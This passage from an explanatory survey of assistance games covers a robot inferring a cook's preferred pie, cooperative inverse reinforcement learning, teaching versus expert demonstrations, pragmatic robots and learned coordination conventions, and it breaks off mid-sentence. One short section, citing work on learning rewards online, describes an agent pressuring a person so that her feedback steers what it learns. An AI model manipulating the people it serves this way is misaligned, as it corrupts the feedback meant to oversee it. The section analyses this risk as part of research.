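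Now suppose that the freezer holds an apple pie that takes one step to heat, and that Alice wants only one pie. The acting module plans as if its present belief were final, so it compares 3.3 for heating the apple pie now with 3.0 for making a crust and guessing, and it heats the apple pie. Making a crust and then asking is still worth 7.2, but the acting module misses this because its calculation leaves out any future answer. A schedule that begins with two steps of learning avoids the mistake but leaves the robot idle while Alice is away, and earns 6.66. To do better, the acting module would need to predict what the learning module will find out, and then the two would no longer be separate.

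*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) presents a method for planning the proposals an assistant should make to people with limited reasoning ability. It also cites this coupling of inference and control as the difference between its method and active reward learning.

### Plans that depend on future feedback

Shah named three things that an assistive robot can do and a reward learner cannot. The first is to make plans that depend on feedback it has yet to receive, as in the pie example. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argued that people are slightly wrong when they credit such behaviour to uncertainty and expect a robot that doubts its objective to be careful until it knows more. An agent that expects no future observation to change its belief maximises the average of the reward functions it considers possible, however uncertain it is.

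Suppose Alice has gone abroad and nobody can reach her. The robot is as uncertain as before, with three equally likely fillings, or about 1.58 bits of entropy. But it now bakes a random pie immediately, as it would if it knew every pie was worth 3.3. It does so because the expected information gain from asking has fallen from 1.58 bits to zero. michaelcohen defines this gain as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's future belief from its present one. Shah agreed in a reply that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is still something to learn.

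Asking before baking and asking after making the crust both yield 1.58 bits, but the first plan earns 6.39 and the second earns 7.2. The difference comes from the order of the work and the question, so expected information isn't the whole explanation either.

michaelcohen also raised a worry about what happens later. An agent's expected information gain tends towards zero, so it had better understand the true reward well by the time it stops learning. Shah thought it too strict to require that the agent be able to work out the optimal policy by then. A household robot need not find the best possible cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

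### When the objective arrives later

Turner and colleagues model a human who stays silent until a random time *t*, when she announces her complete reward function. They call this a delayed-specification game. Because the assistant cannot cause the announcement, the model isolates the effect of future feedback. The game is communicative but not two-phase, since the assistant acts both before and after it learns the reward function.

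Turner and colleagues proved that, for any distribution of *t*, the assistant's actions before the announcement should maximise

E[ Σ γⁱ r̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps *i* before the announcement. Here r̄(s) is the average reward in state *s* over all possible θ, and V̄(s) is the average of what the assistant could earn from *s* onwards once it knew θ. The first term rewards a good guess, and the second rewards being in a position to serve many different objectives. If the average reward is the same in every state, only the second term matters. If the announcement is never going to come, only the first does.

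The pie example fits this form if Alice announces her filling at the start of the second step without being asked. Making the crust beforehand is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. Doing nothing beforehand is worth 8.4, because the robot can heat the frozen pie at once if she says apple, but must still make the crust first for the other two fillings. Heating the frozen pie before she speaks is worth 3.3 and leaves the robot no choice to make once she does. Keeping options open is therefore different from doing nothing, and the best preparation is work that every likely objective needs. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* contains a similar result for robots that share control with a person: acting on only the most likely goal is usually worse than using the whole belief, but is just as good if all the goals call for the same assistance.

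Turner and colleagues used the game to study side effects, such as a robot breaking furniture because it is rewarded only for crossing the room. They tested an existing method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated goals, relative to doing nothing. In one small grid world, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way to its target, and in another it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true objective, and its score then included the most it could still earn under that objective.

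When the true objective penalised the side effect, the cautious agent beat an ordinary one by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. When Turner and colleagues reversed that objective, so that the side effect was desirable and reaching the target was not, the cautious agent lost by only 2 and 20 points respectively. Across 1,000 random objectives, it did better on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the other, and Turner and colleagues did not know why the two differed. They showed that the method scores well by the standard of the delayed-specification game in some cases, but did not prove that it solves the game.

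The theory still needs a probability distribution over objectives, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify. For example, if a restaurant never considers that a customer might want fish, it will not keep that option open.

### Asking only what matters

The second behaviour is choosing which questions to ask. Shah imagined a household robot that starts up and tries to learn all of θ. It asks when its owner likes to have dinner, which is sensible. Then it asks what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All her answers would tell it something about her reward function, but most would never affect what it does. An assistive robot can predict this and put off questions like the one about aliens unless they become relevant.

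A reward learner can avoid irrelevant questions if it considers how it will use the answers, but it cannot postpone a question until it becomes relevant. Suppose that knowing Alice's favourite colour would be worth 5 if the house needed painting, that there is a 10% chance of this happening, and that asking a question subtracts 1 from the return. (These numbers are again invented, and they ignore discounting.) A robot designed to learn as much as possible asks now, for an expected return of 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. A reward learner that considers how likely it is to use the answer doesn't ask, and gets 0. An assistive robot waits and asks only if the house turns out to need painting, for an expected return of 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4.

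Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested the first of these abilities with language models. Their system, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the user. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's possible answers, updates its belief and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks only if

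expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

The same rule applies to the pie. Once the crust is ready and Alice is home, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and adding the most likely filling at once is worth 10 times the probability the robot assigns to it. The robot should therefore ask unless it is at least 80% sure. Now suppose Alice is almost indifferent, so that a wrong pie is worth 9 instead of 0. With three equally likely fillings, the robot is just as uncertain about which one she prefers, but guessing is worth 9.3, and asking can only lower the return. A robot that asked until its uncertainty fell below some threshold would treat both cases alike.

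On a benchmark of household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did somewhat better than a system that always asked. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered without asking first, since it could learn as much from a correction as from a question. Language models also played the users, although REVOIR's own model of the user differed from the simulator. How well it would predict real people's answers is still unknown.

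Better questions alone are not evidence of an assistive design, because reward learners can also improve their questions without merging learning and control. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot worked out which aspects of a task a person's teaching had covered poorly, then asked the person to compare options that targeted those gaps. In simulations with few questions, this beat a standard method of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8%.

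### Learning while the human works

The third behaviour requires no questions. In another of Shah's examples, a robot first puts dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which anyone would want. Meanwhile it sees the human collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake an entire cake and then help the next time, whereas an assistive robot can learn and help on the same occasion, provided it knows enough about the world, and about what people are likely to want, to act with some confidence.

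This is a weaker argument for full integration than the pie example. The robot has to keep updating its belief while it works, which rules out a strict two-phase design, but it does not have to plan around what it will learn later. Fern and colleagues' method simply averaged over goals, without planning around future evidence, and still saved students about half of their actions in the door game and the kitchen. Anticipating future evidence helps further only when doing so would change what the robot does now.

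Learning during the task also creates a risk of manipulation. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* points out that if an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, the agent could manipulate the person's feedback to influence what it learns. A robot that scores 10 for baking whatever Alice asks for might pressure her into asking for apple, because there is already an apple pie in the freezer.

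In an assistance game, pressuring Alice to say "apple" should not help the robot, because θ stays the same whatever she says. If the robot's human model includes the effect of the pressure, then P("apple" | θ) is the same for every θ. By Bayes' rule, her answer leaves the belief at one third, and the apple pie is still worth only 3.3. If the model leaves the pressure out, the robot has no motive to apply it. But if it applies pressure by accident, it will believe her answer, so its protection against being misled depends on how accurate the human model is.

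### What the comparison is about

Shah distinguished what an AI system does from how people train it. Developers could use the same kind of human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistant or one that behaves like a reward learner, so the comparison concerns only how the finished system behaves. He said in 2022 that the paper writes down some mathematics, considers agents that are optimal for it, and examines whether such agents are what people want. How to build such an agent in practice is a separate question.

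POMDPs are so hard to solve that researchers can compute an exactly optimal assistant only for small problems. Training a neural network avoids this calculation, but it selects a system by how it behaves on the training examples. Two systems could bake the same pies in training, one because it plans to learn what Alice wants and the other because it has picked up a habit of making crusts first, yet act quite differently in a new kitchen. Turner and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their model formally describes a desired motivation but doesn't show how to train it into an AI system.

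Shah still thought people should apply the main point, which is that AI systems should learn about human preferences while acting on them, instead of first working out human values and then optimising for them. He planned to keep pressing for this, including in projects at DeepMind, where he worked. He did not plan to do more of the mathematics himself, and he thought working on algorithms that optimise the model directly was a less valuable use of his time.

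## A human who can teach: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Fixing the human's policy turns an assistance game into a POMDP, but then she can't choose what to show the robot. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) she can, and the aim is to find an optimal pair of policies, one for her and one for the robot. Both receive the same reward, which is higher when the robot knows more about θ, so the human may give up a little reward now to inform it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore did not need to add a separate reward for teaching.

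### A coordinator who does not know θ

When both players choose their policies, they seem to face an endless regress, in which the robot forms a belief about the human's goal, she forms one about the robot's belief, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule δ that tells the human what to do for each possible θ. She then applies the rule to the actual θ, which only she knows. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had developed this method for teams of controllers in general in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012).

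Take the cook who can raise a hand before baking starts. The coordinator has four rules to choose from: left for apple and right for cherry, the reverse, always left, or always right. If the rule uses a different hand for each filling, one signal tells the robot which pie she wants. If she raises the same hand for both, the robot learns nothing. In general, once the human has acted, the belief keeps only those θ for which the rule prescribes what she did:

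b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and 0 otherwise.

Every CIRL game has a matching single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and for any policy pair in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same expected return (Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper). Given any policy pair, the coordinator can work out from the public history what the human would do next for each θ, and use the resulting list as its rule. Conversely, the human and the robot can each work out what the coordinator would choose, because it uses only information they both have. The robot then takes the action meant for it, and the human takes the action the rule lists for her θ.

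A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper suspected an error here, because the coordinator's choice includes a rule for the human, which the robot cannot carry out. But the robot only has to know the rule so that it can interpret what she does. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the argument in both directions.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies needs very little memory, because the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depends only on these and θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed, which grows with every step. CIRL avoids this growth because the only private information is θ, which never changes.

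However, the coordinator has a huge number of actions to choose from. There are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| possible rules, and it can combine each with any robot action. With 5 human actions, 5 robot actions and 10 values of θ, it has 5¹⁰ × 5, or about 49 million, choices at every step, compared with 5 if the human's policy were fixed.

### Removing the exponential factor

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. POMDP algorithms often work with conditional plans. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ to take now and, for each action the human might take, a further plan σ′ to follow afterwards. The algorithm stores the value of every plan separately for each hidden state, as α(s, θ; σ). Usually nobody in the problem knows the hidden state, so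 these values are only an intermediate step on the way to an average over the belief. In CIRL the human does know it, so α(s, θ; σ) is exactly what she can expect to earn if the robot follows σ. The algorithm can therefore look up her best action instead of searching for it:

α(s, θ; σ) = max [ r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α(s′, θ; σ′) ],

where the maximum is over her actions aᴴ and the sum is over next states s′. Given the robot's plan, what she should do if she wants apple has no bearing on what she should do if she wants cherry. In the example with 10 values of θ, this means comparing 5 actions 10 times for each state and plan, instead of considering all 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the update still finds an optimal pair.

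The same update works for people who make mistakes. The bracket is the human's Q-value for the action aᴴ, so the modeller can replace the maximum with an average of the Q-values, weighted by the Boltzmann probability of each action. Any other model of the human's choice also works if it depends on these Q-values. The result is the robot's best plan given that the human responds to it imperfectly. The human still has to anticipate the robot's actions, because the Q-values are calculated from the robot's plan.

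Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task in which a human and a robot each prepare at most one ingredient per step and earn a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds to find the exact solution, while the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes, while the new one took only 0.31 seconds with six recipes. Combined with approximate planning, the new method could handle a version with about 10¹⁰ states. However, the number of robot plans can still grow very rapidly, and in the worst case the problem remains as hard as other POMDPs.

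### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show that a human can do better by teaching than by simply doing the task well. It is an apprenticeship game, their name for a two-phase problem with a learning phase and a deployment phase, each of which lasts one step here. The human makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If they make *p* paperclips and *q* staples between them, the reward is

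θp + (1 − θ)q,

where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A human with θ = 0 cares only about staples, and one with θ = 1 only about paperclips.

By Theorem 2, the robot in the deployment phase of any two-phase problem should maximise the average reward under its belief. In this game, that means acting as if θ were equal to its mean under that belief.

Suppose first that the human makes whatever is worth the most to her immediately, as an expert would if no robot existed. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, its belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, because their expected value is 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, against 50 for making 50 of each. Similarly, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing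 one of each. The robot is doing inverse reinforcement learning followed by optimisation, which is its best response to a human who acts like an expert.

Suppose a human has θ = 0.49 and knows how the robot will respond. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples earn 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

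Counting both players' work, she is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. Making staples is as good as an even mix when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The game is symmetrical, so she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot has no reason to change its responses. After two staples, its mean estimate of θ is 0.22 instead of 0.25, which makes 90 staples an even better choice. After one of each, the mean is 0.5, so an even mix is still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other.

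With expert demonstrations, the expected reward is 92 times the average of 1 − θ between 0 and 0.5, which is 92 × 0.75. With teaching, it is

2 × ∫ 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 = 63.73 + 5.54,

where the integral runs from 0 to 41/92. For comparison, a robot that knew θ would switch to an even mix where 90(1 − θ) = 50, at θ = 4/9, and the human could simply make whatever she liked best.

| | Expected reward |
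|---|---|
| Human demonstrates as an expert | 69.00 |
| Human teaches | 69.27 |
| Robot knows θ | 69.28 |

The robot's ignorance reduces the reward by only 0.28 in this game, and teaching recovers 98% of that loss. But the example still proves Theorem 3, that in some apprenticeship games the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to stop giving them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour their robots assume.

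In this game, the result arises only because the human and the robot have different actions available. If the human could also make 90 of one item or 50 of each, an expert would switch to the even mix at θ = 4/9, exactly where the robot should. Copying her would then be ideal, and she would gain nothing by teaching. But a difference in actions is only one reason an expert demonstration can leave out something the robot needs to know.

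### Teaching a robot to navigate

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment, the human and the robot had the same moves. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of a grid. The robot then started again from a random square and had to find high rewards on its own. The grid had either three or ten known points, each with a feature φ that was strongest close to the point, and θ gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1.

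The robot estimated θ by maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for weights that would lead to the same feature totals as the demonstration. Computing her exact best response to this robot would have been too slow, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. They first calculated the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect to see from someone with the true θ, then chose the path τ that maximised

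φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression of θ. The number η sets the balance between them. In an example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions in each condition and measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew θ.

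| | 3 features: regret | 3 features: error in θ | 10 features: regret | 10 features: error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Teaching demonstration | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed almost all the regret with three features and about three quarters of it with ten. In the ten-feature case, the robot's estimate of the reward function was hardly better than before. A robot can learn where to go from a single path without learning how much the human likes every other place.

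The benefit also depended on how rational the robot expected her to be. If it assumed she moved at random, it learned nothing from her path. If it assumed she was perfectly rational, many values of θ led to the same optimal path, so she couldn't show which was hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes, when the robot allowed for some mistakes.

The test favoured teaching, because the simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot used. One reviewer suggested that the expert might have done poorly because the robot saw only one demonstration, and another noted the lack of an experiment with real data. An expert who started from several squares would probably have shown the robot more of the grid.

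### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) borrows two terms from research on teaching and language. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach the robot what she wants. A pragmatic robot expects this and interprets her actions accordingly, as a listener takes "some of the guests have arrived" to mean that others have not. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew what she wants.

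In one example, a human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and bread, but only salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she does nothing. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have chopped spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. The literal robot also sees her do nothing, but it still gets the recipe wrong.

Fisac and colleagues model the human as Boltzmann-rational, with Q-values that include the effect of her action on the robot's belief. The calculation is therefore circular, because her choice depends on how the robot will interpret it and the interpretation depends on how she chooses. They work backwards from the last step, looking at each step for a human policy and a robot interpretation that are consistent with each other. With four recipes, the resulting human and robot succeeded 97% of the time when her rationality β was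 5, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a human who ignored its learning. When β was 1, the rates were 29% and 24%, because neither robot can learn much from someone who acts almost at random.

In Malik and colleagues' solutions, the human sometimes teaches the robot by waiting. For example, a sandwich and a tomato soup both need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits. Preparing bread would be useful, but it might make the robot think the human wants soup.

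Real people also change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) asked people to move across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half of them just played for points. The other half, the teachers, knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid. The players took efficient routes, whereas the teachers made detours over several safe colours and sometimes looped on them. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that nobody was teaching, learned the values of the tiles better from the teachers.

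### What a literal robot cannot learn

If teaching also helps a literal robot, the reason to want a pragmatic one is less obvious. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a limit on literal robots, which they call an inference ceiling. When one action is optimal for two different goals, a literal robot cannot become certain which goal the human has, however rational it thinks she is.

They illustrate this with a small building task, which works as follows in a simplified version. Human and robot are building either a square or an L from four blocks, and two blocks already stand one on top of the other. She places the third block and the robot places the fourth. If she wants the square, the third block has to go at the side. If she wants the L, it can go at the side or on top, and a human who isn't thinking about the robot picks one of these at random. When the robot sees a block at the side,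 its belief in the square rises from *b* to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If *b* starts at 0.2, it rises only to one third, so the robot completes the L. The robot also completes the L if she puts the block on top, so nothing she can do will get her a square.

A pedagogic human who wants the L always puts the block on top, since that leaves no doubt. A pragmatic robot knows this, takes a block at the side to mean the square, and gets both shapes right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this kind of reasoning reveals the goal in a single step. The robot needs to go through it only once, working out how a literal robot would respond, then how a human would teach that robot, and then how to respond to that human.

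### When the robot expects teaching and gets none

The pragmatic robot has a weakness of its own. Suppose that the human wants the square 20% of the time, as the robot's prior assumes, but places her block without thinking about the robot. Half the time that she wants an L, she puts the block at the side and the robot builds a square. The success rates for all four combinations are:

| | Human ignores the robot's learning | Human teaches |
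|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the four combinations come in this order in every game with a shared reward. Write H₀ for a human who ignores the robot's learning and R₀ for the literal robot, the best response to her. H₁ is a human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot, the best response to H₁. Then

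U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own human, and the middle one holds because H₁ is an improvement on H₀. So a robot that wrongly expects teaching always does at least as badly as one that fails to notice teaching. This is true even if H₁ is an imperfect teacher.

Whether a literal or a pragmatic robot is the better choice depends on how many people teach, so the ranking does not show that a literal robot is better. In the building example, the literal robot succeeds 80% of the time whether or not the person teaches. The pragmatic robot succeeds 100% of the time with people who teach and 60% with people who don't, so it is better if more than half of people teach.

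Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on Ho and colleagues' tile data. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worst with the people who had simply played for points. But even with those who had tried to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from that model. It described only 70% of the real teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot still did better in this simulation, so the real teachers must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

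A more accurate human model does not necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions much better, but the robot inferred the tile values no better than before. They also constructed an example with two goals and nine observed actions, in which one model assigns the actions four times the probability that the other does but gives the correct goals a combined probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse predictor. The better predictor is more accurate about how often people take an action that is possible under only one of the goals. That action always reveals the goal, so predicting its frequency doesn't help to infer goals. The worse predictor infers the goals better because it is more accurate about the one ambiguous action.

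Malik and colleagues also paired different kinds of robots and humans in simulation, with four recipes and three ingredients. The table shows how often each pair completed the right recipe. A noisy human is Boltzmann-rational, and an exact one makes no mistakes.

| Actual human | Robot expects exact teaching | Robot expects noisy teaching | Robot expects exact non-teaching | Robot expects noisy non-teaching |
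|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, exact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Does not teach, exact | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Does not teach, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behavior mattered far more here than the robot's expectations. When an exact human started to teach, the success rate rose from 70% to 100%, even with a robot that expected no teaching. With a noisy human who did not teach, the success rate fell from 48% to 41% when the robot expected teaching. The robot that expected teaching reached 74% with the exact human who did not teach, but its lead over the robot designed for her is probably chance, because in theory no robot should do better with her than that one. Hadfield-Menell suggests that mismatches are fairly harmless in this task because even a human who teaches still has to cook, so both robots interpret most of her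 actions in much the same way.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pragmatic robots on different grounds, arguing that such a robot is easier to steer even if its model of the human is wrong. In the building example, the success rate is 60% only while she keeps placing her blocks at random. Once she sees how the robot responds, she can get either shape every time, whereas with the literal robot she can never get a square. This argument supports pragmatic robots for people who use them often enough to learn how they respond. It gives little support for using them with first-time users or where a single mistake would have serious consequences.

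There is little evidence yet from people working with such robots. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. Overall, they succeeded only marginally more often with the pragmatic one (p = 0.08), but they did clearly better with it when there were five recipes to tell apart. Ten of the 12 preferred it. But the experimenters had told them which robot was designed to expect teaching, and 10 of them had a technical background. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot.

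### Agreeing on a code

Even if both players are willing and able to teach and learn, they may use different codes, as with the cook's hand signals. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on whichever convention stands out, and that robots will need to take this into account.

Actions that do useful work are less arbitrary than hand signals, but the same action can still mean different things under different conventions. Suppose that the robot in the paperclip game makes 90 staples when it sees two paperclips, and 90 paperclips when it sees two staples. A human who knows this should make paperclips to ask for staples. Together they earn 68.28, about 1 less than the optimal pair, and neither can do better by changing policy alone. But if she makes staples to ask for staples with this robot, as she would in the optimal pair, they earn 24.80. They would have earned 51.50 if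 the robot had ignored her and always made 50 of each.

The coordinator finds the best pair of policies by planning for both players at once, which assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think that the solutions might help to train people to be better teachers. Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that a person's policy is neither arbitrary nor controllable, because biology, training and upbringing all limit it. A designer can therefore compute an optimal pair of policies and install the robot's, but the human will follow hers only if she works it out, learns it or already happens to behave that way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies the case in which the two players have to learn their policies separately,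 through repeated interaction.

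## Two players learning to coordinate: repeated assistance games

A designer can give the assistant its half of an optimal pair of policies, but if several pairs are equally good, the human may be following her half of a different one. The Cat & Dog game shows how much reward this mistake can lose. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used it in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* to test how well language models coordinate with partners they have never met. Alice, the human, sees either a cat or a dog (θ), and Bob, the assistant, has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without changing their reward, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces their reward by 5. A correct guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also back out for a reward of 1 or less.

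| | Bob takes "on" to mean cat | Bob takes "on" to mean dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses "on" for cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice uses "on" for dog | −10 | 10 |

Both codes are optimal. If Alice and Bob each choose one by tossing a coin, they earn 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. If their codes match with probability *p*, signalling earns them 20p − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only if *p* is above 0.75.

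Pairs of different language models scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was better but used "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, as Bob, assumed that "on" naturally meant dog. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the wall. But in games with enough time to build a convention, the same instruction made them keep choosing the safe option.

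People may bring conventions with them. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) studied Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. When two people played together, the cards they played failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. For simulated pairs of rule-based programs, the difference was about zero. Many of these people probably knew the conventions that the online Hanabi community publishes, so strangers might share fewer conventions.

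### Building up a code by trial and error

The philosopher David Lewis described the general form of this game in 1969, in which the signals mean nothing at first. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyses a very simple way to learn it. Suppose the cook who signals with her hands bakes with the assistant every day, and wants apple as often as cherry. In each situation, both players keep a tally for each choice they could make. Every tally starts at 1, and a player makes each choice with probability proportional to its tally. Whenever a pie comes out right, both add 1 to the tally for the choice they just made.

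At first, half the pies are right. Say that she raises her left hand for apple and the assistant happens to bake apple. The next time she wants apple, the chance of success is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.61,

where the first term is for her left hand and the second for her right. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that with two goals and two signals, this process ends in a perfect code with probability 1. Chance decides which code it is.

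With three fillings and three signals, the players can get stuck in a flawed code. The cook might raise either hand for apple and ring a bell for both blueberry and cherry. The assistant then always gets apple pies right but has to guess after the bell, so a third of all pies are wrong. The cook gains nothing by raising her left hand for blueberry, because the assistant would bake apple. Hu and colleagues proved that learners end up in codes like this with positive probability.

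To learn this way, the human only has to remember what worked. But the theorems do not establish how long learning takes, and they cover only games in which signals have no other use. Other convergence proofs cover much broader classes of environment, but they assume that the human eventually acts optimally and always finds it worthwhile to correct the robot's mistakes. Even with these assumptions, they show only that the two players approach strategies that are best responses to each other, and a different pair of strategies may be better.

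### A repeated game with a guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, aims for a fixed share of what the best pair would earn. Human and assistant play T rounds. Nature fixes a sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T before play begins, and any sequence is allowed. In round *t*:

1. The human sees θₜ and takes an action aᴴ.
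2. The assistant sees aᴴ but not θₜ, and responds with aᴿ.
3. Both receive the reward r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θₜ), which lies between 0 and 1.

Unlike the assistant in the original CIRL game, this one sees the reward. It learns how well its own response worked, but not how well others would have, and θ may change in the next round. The human knows θₜ, so she can work out the reward for every combination of actions.

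Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret,

R_T(α) = α max Σ r(πᴴ(θₜ), πᴿ(πᴴ(θₜ)); θₜ) − Σ r(aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θₜ).

Both sums run over the rounds, and the maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies. With α = 1, this is how much less reward the players got than the best fixed pair in hindsight. Suppose the best pair would have got 900 out of 1,000 pies right and the players got 600 right. Their regret is 900 − 600 = 300 for α = 1, but for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, it is 569 − 600 = −31.

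The main theorem provides a polynomial-time algorithm for each player. With α = 1 − 1/e, their expected regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would.

### Menus with diminishing returns

With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. As in Malik and colleagues' method, the human's half follows easily from the assistant's. What remains is the assistant's policy, which works like a menu: each of her actions calls up one response. If S is the set of action–response pairs on the menu, its value to a human with preference θ is

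V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where the maximum is over the pairs in S.

Suppose the cook wants one of six fruits, each equally often, and the assistant can fetch one of three crates. She can call for one crate with her left hand and one with her right, and the reward is 1 if the crate the assistant fetches contains the fruit she wants.

| Crate | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | apples, blueberries, cherries, damsons |
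| B | apples, blueberries, elderberries |
| C | cherries, damsons, figs |

On an empty menu, crate B serves three of the six fruits. If her left hand already brings crate A, putting crate B on her right hand adds only elderberries. A new response helps only as far as it beats the best one already on the menu, and that best one can only improve as the menu grows. Mathematicians call such a function submodular, meaning that

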